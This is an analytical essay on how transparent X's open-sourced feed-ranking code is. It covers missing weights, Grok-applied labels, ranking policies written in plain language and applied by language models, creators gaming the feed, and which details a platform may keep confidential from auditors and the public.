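Bekavac and Mayer found 13 gaps in code that X's main feed still uses, including published weights that would have given every post a score of zero. The components that decide which posts appear, and in what order, were among the hardest to inspect. "Evergreen" posts can get extra routes into feeds, though these routes are off by default in the published version. If X has turned them on, users would plausibly be entitled to hear about them as a main parameter, but the code doesn't show who picks the posts or why.

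The release also included parts of the 2023 system that X's new feed no longer used, and those parts referred to 36 settings that the release didn't define. A reader who didn't realize this code was out of date could have accused X of applying rules it had already dropped.

X published a rewritten system in January 2026. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called it "redacted" and said such releases give a "pretense" of transparency. X addressed part of this criticism with another release that August. It included the weights and was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began to let people who had posted at least ten times in the past month download a file showing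 any labels on their account or posts. The file helps creators who suspect a demotion, though they can't learn from a label alone what they did to get it.

According to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide, the things X still withheld in August included Grok's instructions, the trained weights of the live ranking model, the ad auction, and several cutoffs for problem severity, which X had replaced with 9.99.

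One part of X's code does what Lazar asks for when a platform applies a law on a state's behalf. X added a filter that removes some posts from recommendations during Brazil's 2026 elections, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the engineers quoted the relevant statute in a comment above it. A Brazilian can compare the filter with the statute and see whether X went further than the law.

Nobody outside X can confirm from the published code alone that the live system matches it. X could keep a multiplier for a favoured account in a settings file that it never publishes. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check that the two match. Such a check would need repeating, because the rule keeps changing. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's commentary on the releases, records four changes to the weight on "not interested"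 between August and early December, from −43.2 to −55.72.

The penalty for "not interested" seems to have grown by 29%, but only the proportions between weights affect the order of posts. Mick gives the weight on a like as 0.708 in December. If it was 0.5 in August, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports, "not interested" cancelled about 86 equally likely likes then and about 79 now, so the penalty has fallen relative to a like. A citizen who compared only the published penalty over time would have wrongly concluded that it had become stronger.

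### What changes when a language model ranks or labels posts

In 2023 a reader could find the line of Twitter's code that multiplied paying subscribers' scores. Bekavac and Mayer found that this boost no longer ran in the 2025 version. Instead, X gave the ranking model the subscription status of a post's author, among many other inputs. The code doesn't show whether the model learned to favour subscribers, disfavour them or ignore them.

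X's 2023 recommender code used hundreds of hand-made signals, whereas its 2026 system is mostly one transformer, the type of model behind chatbots (helloai, *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*). Outsiders can run the software X released, but anyone who runs it without the live model's trained weights is testing a different recommender.

An auditor with access to the live model could test it without understanding those numbers. Bekavac and Mayer suggest scoring matched posts with the subscription status switched on and off. If 10,000 posts score 8% higher on average with the status on, the model favours subscribers. Lazar has this kind of explanation in mind, and a company could publish the result without publishing the model.

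Labels are harder to check because their meaning depends on the model that applies them. X's 2025 code uses labels from Grok, such as "slop", but doesn't define them. A label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer mention files from Meta's AI agent Muse in which a "safety blocklist" included the websites of the BBC and *The New York Times*. Grok may also label the same post differently on a second run, so auditors need X's stored labels as well as the instructions given to Grok.

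Even a label that doesn't affect ranking may deserve explaining. The 2025 code could use Grok to label posts as left, right or neutral, and count how many of each a user saw. The engineers wrote that this was only for measurement, and nothing in the published code contradicts them. But users don't know that X may record the political leaning of their feeds, and the code can't show what else X does with those records.

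### Ranking policies in plain language

A platform could instead design its recommender to be explainable from the start. The simplest way is to use a few public weights on things people can count. Suppose a feed gives a post 3 points for each reply and 1 point for each like from people the user follows, and subtracts 1 point for every hour since the post appeared. A three-hour-old post with two of these replies and one like scores 4, so it ranks below a one-hour-old post with six likes, which scores 5. Users could check the order by hand. But this feed would be poor at finding strangers' posts, and a group of friends could push a post up by replying to it.

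X's public weights don't give users the same ability, because they multiply predictions that only the model can make. A middle course is to write the policy in plain language and have a language model apply it to each post. The policy might say, "Rank a post lower if its main purpose is to get replies", and give examples of what does and doesn't count. Voters and citizens' panels could debate a policy like this far more easily than a weight of −55.72. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, a model similarly applied a written list of signs of hostility.

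X has added something similar for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. Mick quotes X's description of what happens to a post labeled as fishing for replies: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." Anyone can understand that consequence, but the instructions Grok uses to decide what counts as fishing are not public. Mick also couldn't confirm that X had turned on the last switch.

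A written policy works only as well as the model applies it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, classify text under any policy a developer supplies. In one of OpenAI's own tests, a model had to apply several policies to the same text and get all of them right to score. Even the larger model succeeded less than half the time. The test is strict, since a model that is right 85% of the time on each of five independent rules gets all five right only 44% of the time. Newer models should do better, but a ranking policy with many clauses would face the same problem.

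A highly accurate model can also mislabel many posts. Suppose 1% of posts fish for replies, and a model correctly labels 95% of the posts that do and 95% of the posts that don't. Among 10,000 posts, it catches 95 of the 100 that fish and wrongly labels 495 of the others. If every post labeled as fishing loses reach, about 84% of the authors affected have done nothing wrong.

Consistency matters too, because similar cases should be treated alike. If a model labels a borderline post in 60% of its attempts, two people who post the same text have a 48% chance of getting different labels. Taking the majority of five attempts only reduces that chance to 43%. For a clearer case that gets the label 90% of the time, five attempts reduce the chance from 18% to under 2%. Repetition therefore helps mostly where the policy was already clear. For borderline posts, someone has to improve the policy's wording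 or add an example.

The policy also changes when the company replaces the model, even if its wording stays the same. A platform that wanted people to rely on its policy would have to publish the model's version and rerun the same test posts after each change. It could report error rates separately for each language, since a model may misread jokes in Yoruba more often than in English.

### When published rules help people game the feed

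X published its weights on 13 August 2026. By 17 August, Hutchinson (2026) had passed on advice about how to use them in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. Mick's commentary ends with a long list of what the algorithm promotes or demotes, some of which is harmless. Publication improves the feed if creators learn that X may drop pasted replies and write their own instead, but makes it worse if they learn that a reply from a mutual follower has a weight of 20 and agree to reply to one another.

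Secrecy hadn't prevented gaming before then. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July X was already using Grok to remove accounts from its payment scheme for begging for engagement. Large publishers and marketing agencies can afford to experiment until they work out roughly what a platform rewards. Publishing the weights gives hobbyists the same knowledge, which makes the competition fairer even if it leads to more gaming.

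Weights may not be what most needs hiding. Suppose an honest post has a 2% chance of a reply, and adding "Agree?" raises this to 5%. If the platform takes away all reply points from posts it catches, the trick pays only if

weight × 5% × (1 − chance of getting caught) > weight × 2%

Begging for replies stops benefiting creators once the platform catches more than 60% of such posts, whatever the weight is, because the weight cancels out. Creators who knew exactly how the detector worked could reword the question to bring the share caught below 60%. The weight would matter more if begging for replies took effort or annoyed followers, but in either case creators gain more from knowing how to avoid the detector than from knowing the weight.

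### What a platform may keep secret

Lazar accepts that other considerations, including the danger of gaming, can sometimes override the demand for explanation. Bekavac and Mayer agree that publishing every moderation threshold would help organised groups evade it. But they point out that outsiders can't tell whether X left something out to protect users, to protect its business or to avoid embarrassment. A platform should therefore have to justify each omission separately.

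| Information | Who should have it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The aim, any favours to named accounts, and who can change the rule | Everyone | People need these to judge whether the platform governs properly, and they give little help with gaming |
| Weights | Everyone, perhaps after a month | Old weights are less useful to cheats but still let people see what the platform rewarded |
| A detector's exact instructions and cutoffs | Independent auditors, who publish its error rates | Publication would help people avoid it |
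| What each person has seen and done | Vetted researchers, who publish group results | Publication would violate users' privacy |

A company may also call its weights a trade secret. Its interest in secrecy is real but unrelated to protecting users, and the argument is harder to make now that a competitor has published its own weights.

A confidential audit is enough when the public already has a standard and the only question is whether a system meets it. If the law bars a spam detector from wrongly flagging more than 2% of honest posts in any language, auditors can measure the rate and publish it without revealing how the detector works. But they shouldn't decide in private whether 2% is acceptable, or whether a feed should aim to promote conversation at all, because they would then be setting the rules themselves.

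Auditors must also be free to publish what they find. Users noticed when the company multiplied Musk's scores by 1,000, but nobody would notice a multiplier of 1.2 for a friendly politician. An auditor with access to the settings could find it in an afternoon, but if the auditor had to keep it confidential, voters would never know to object.
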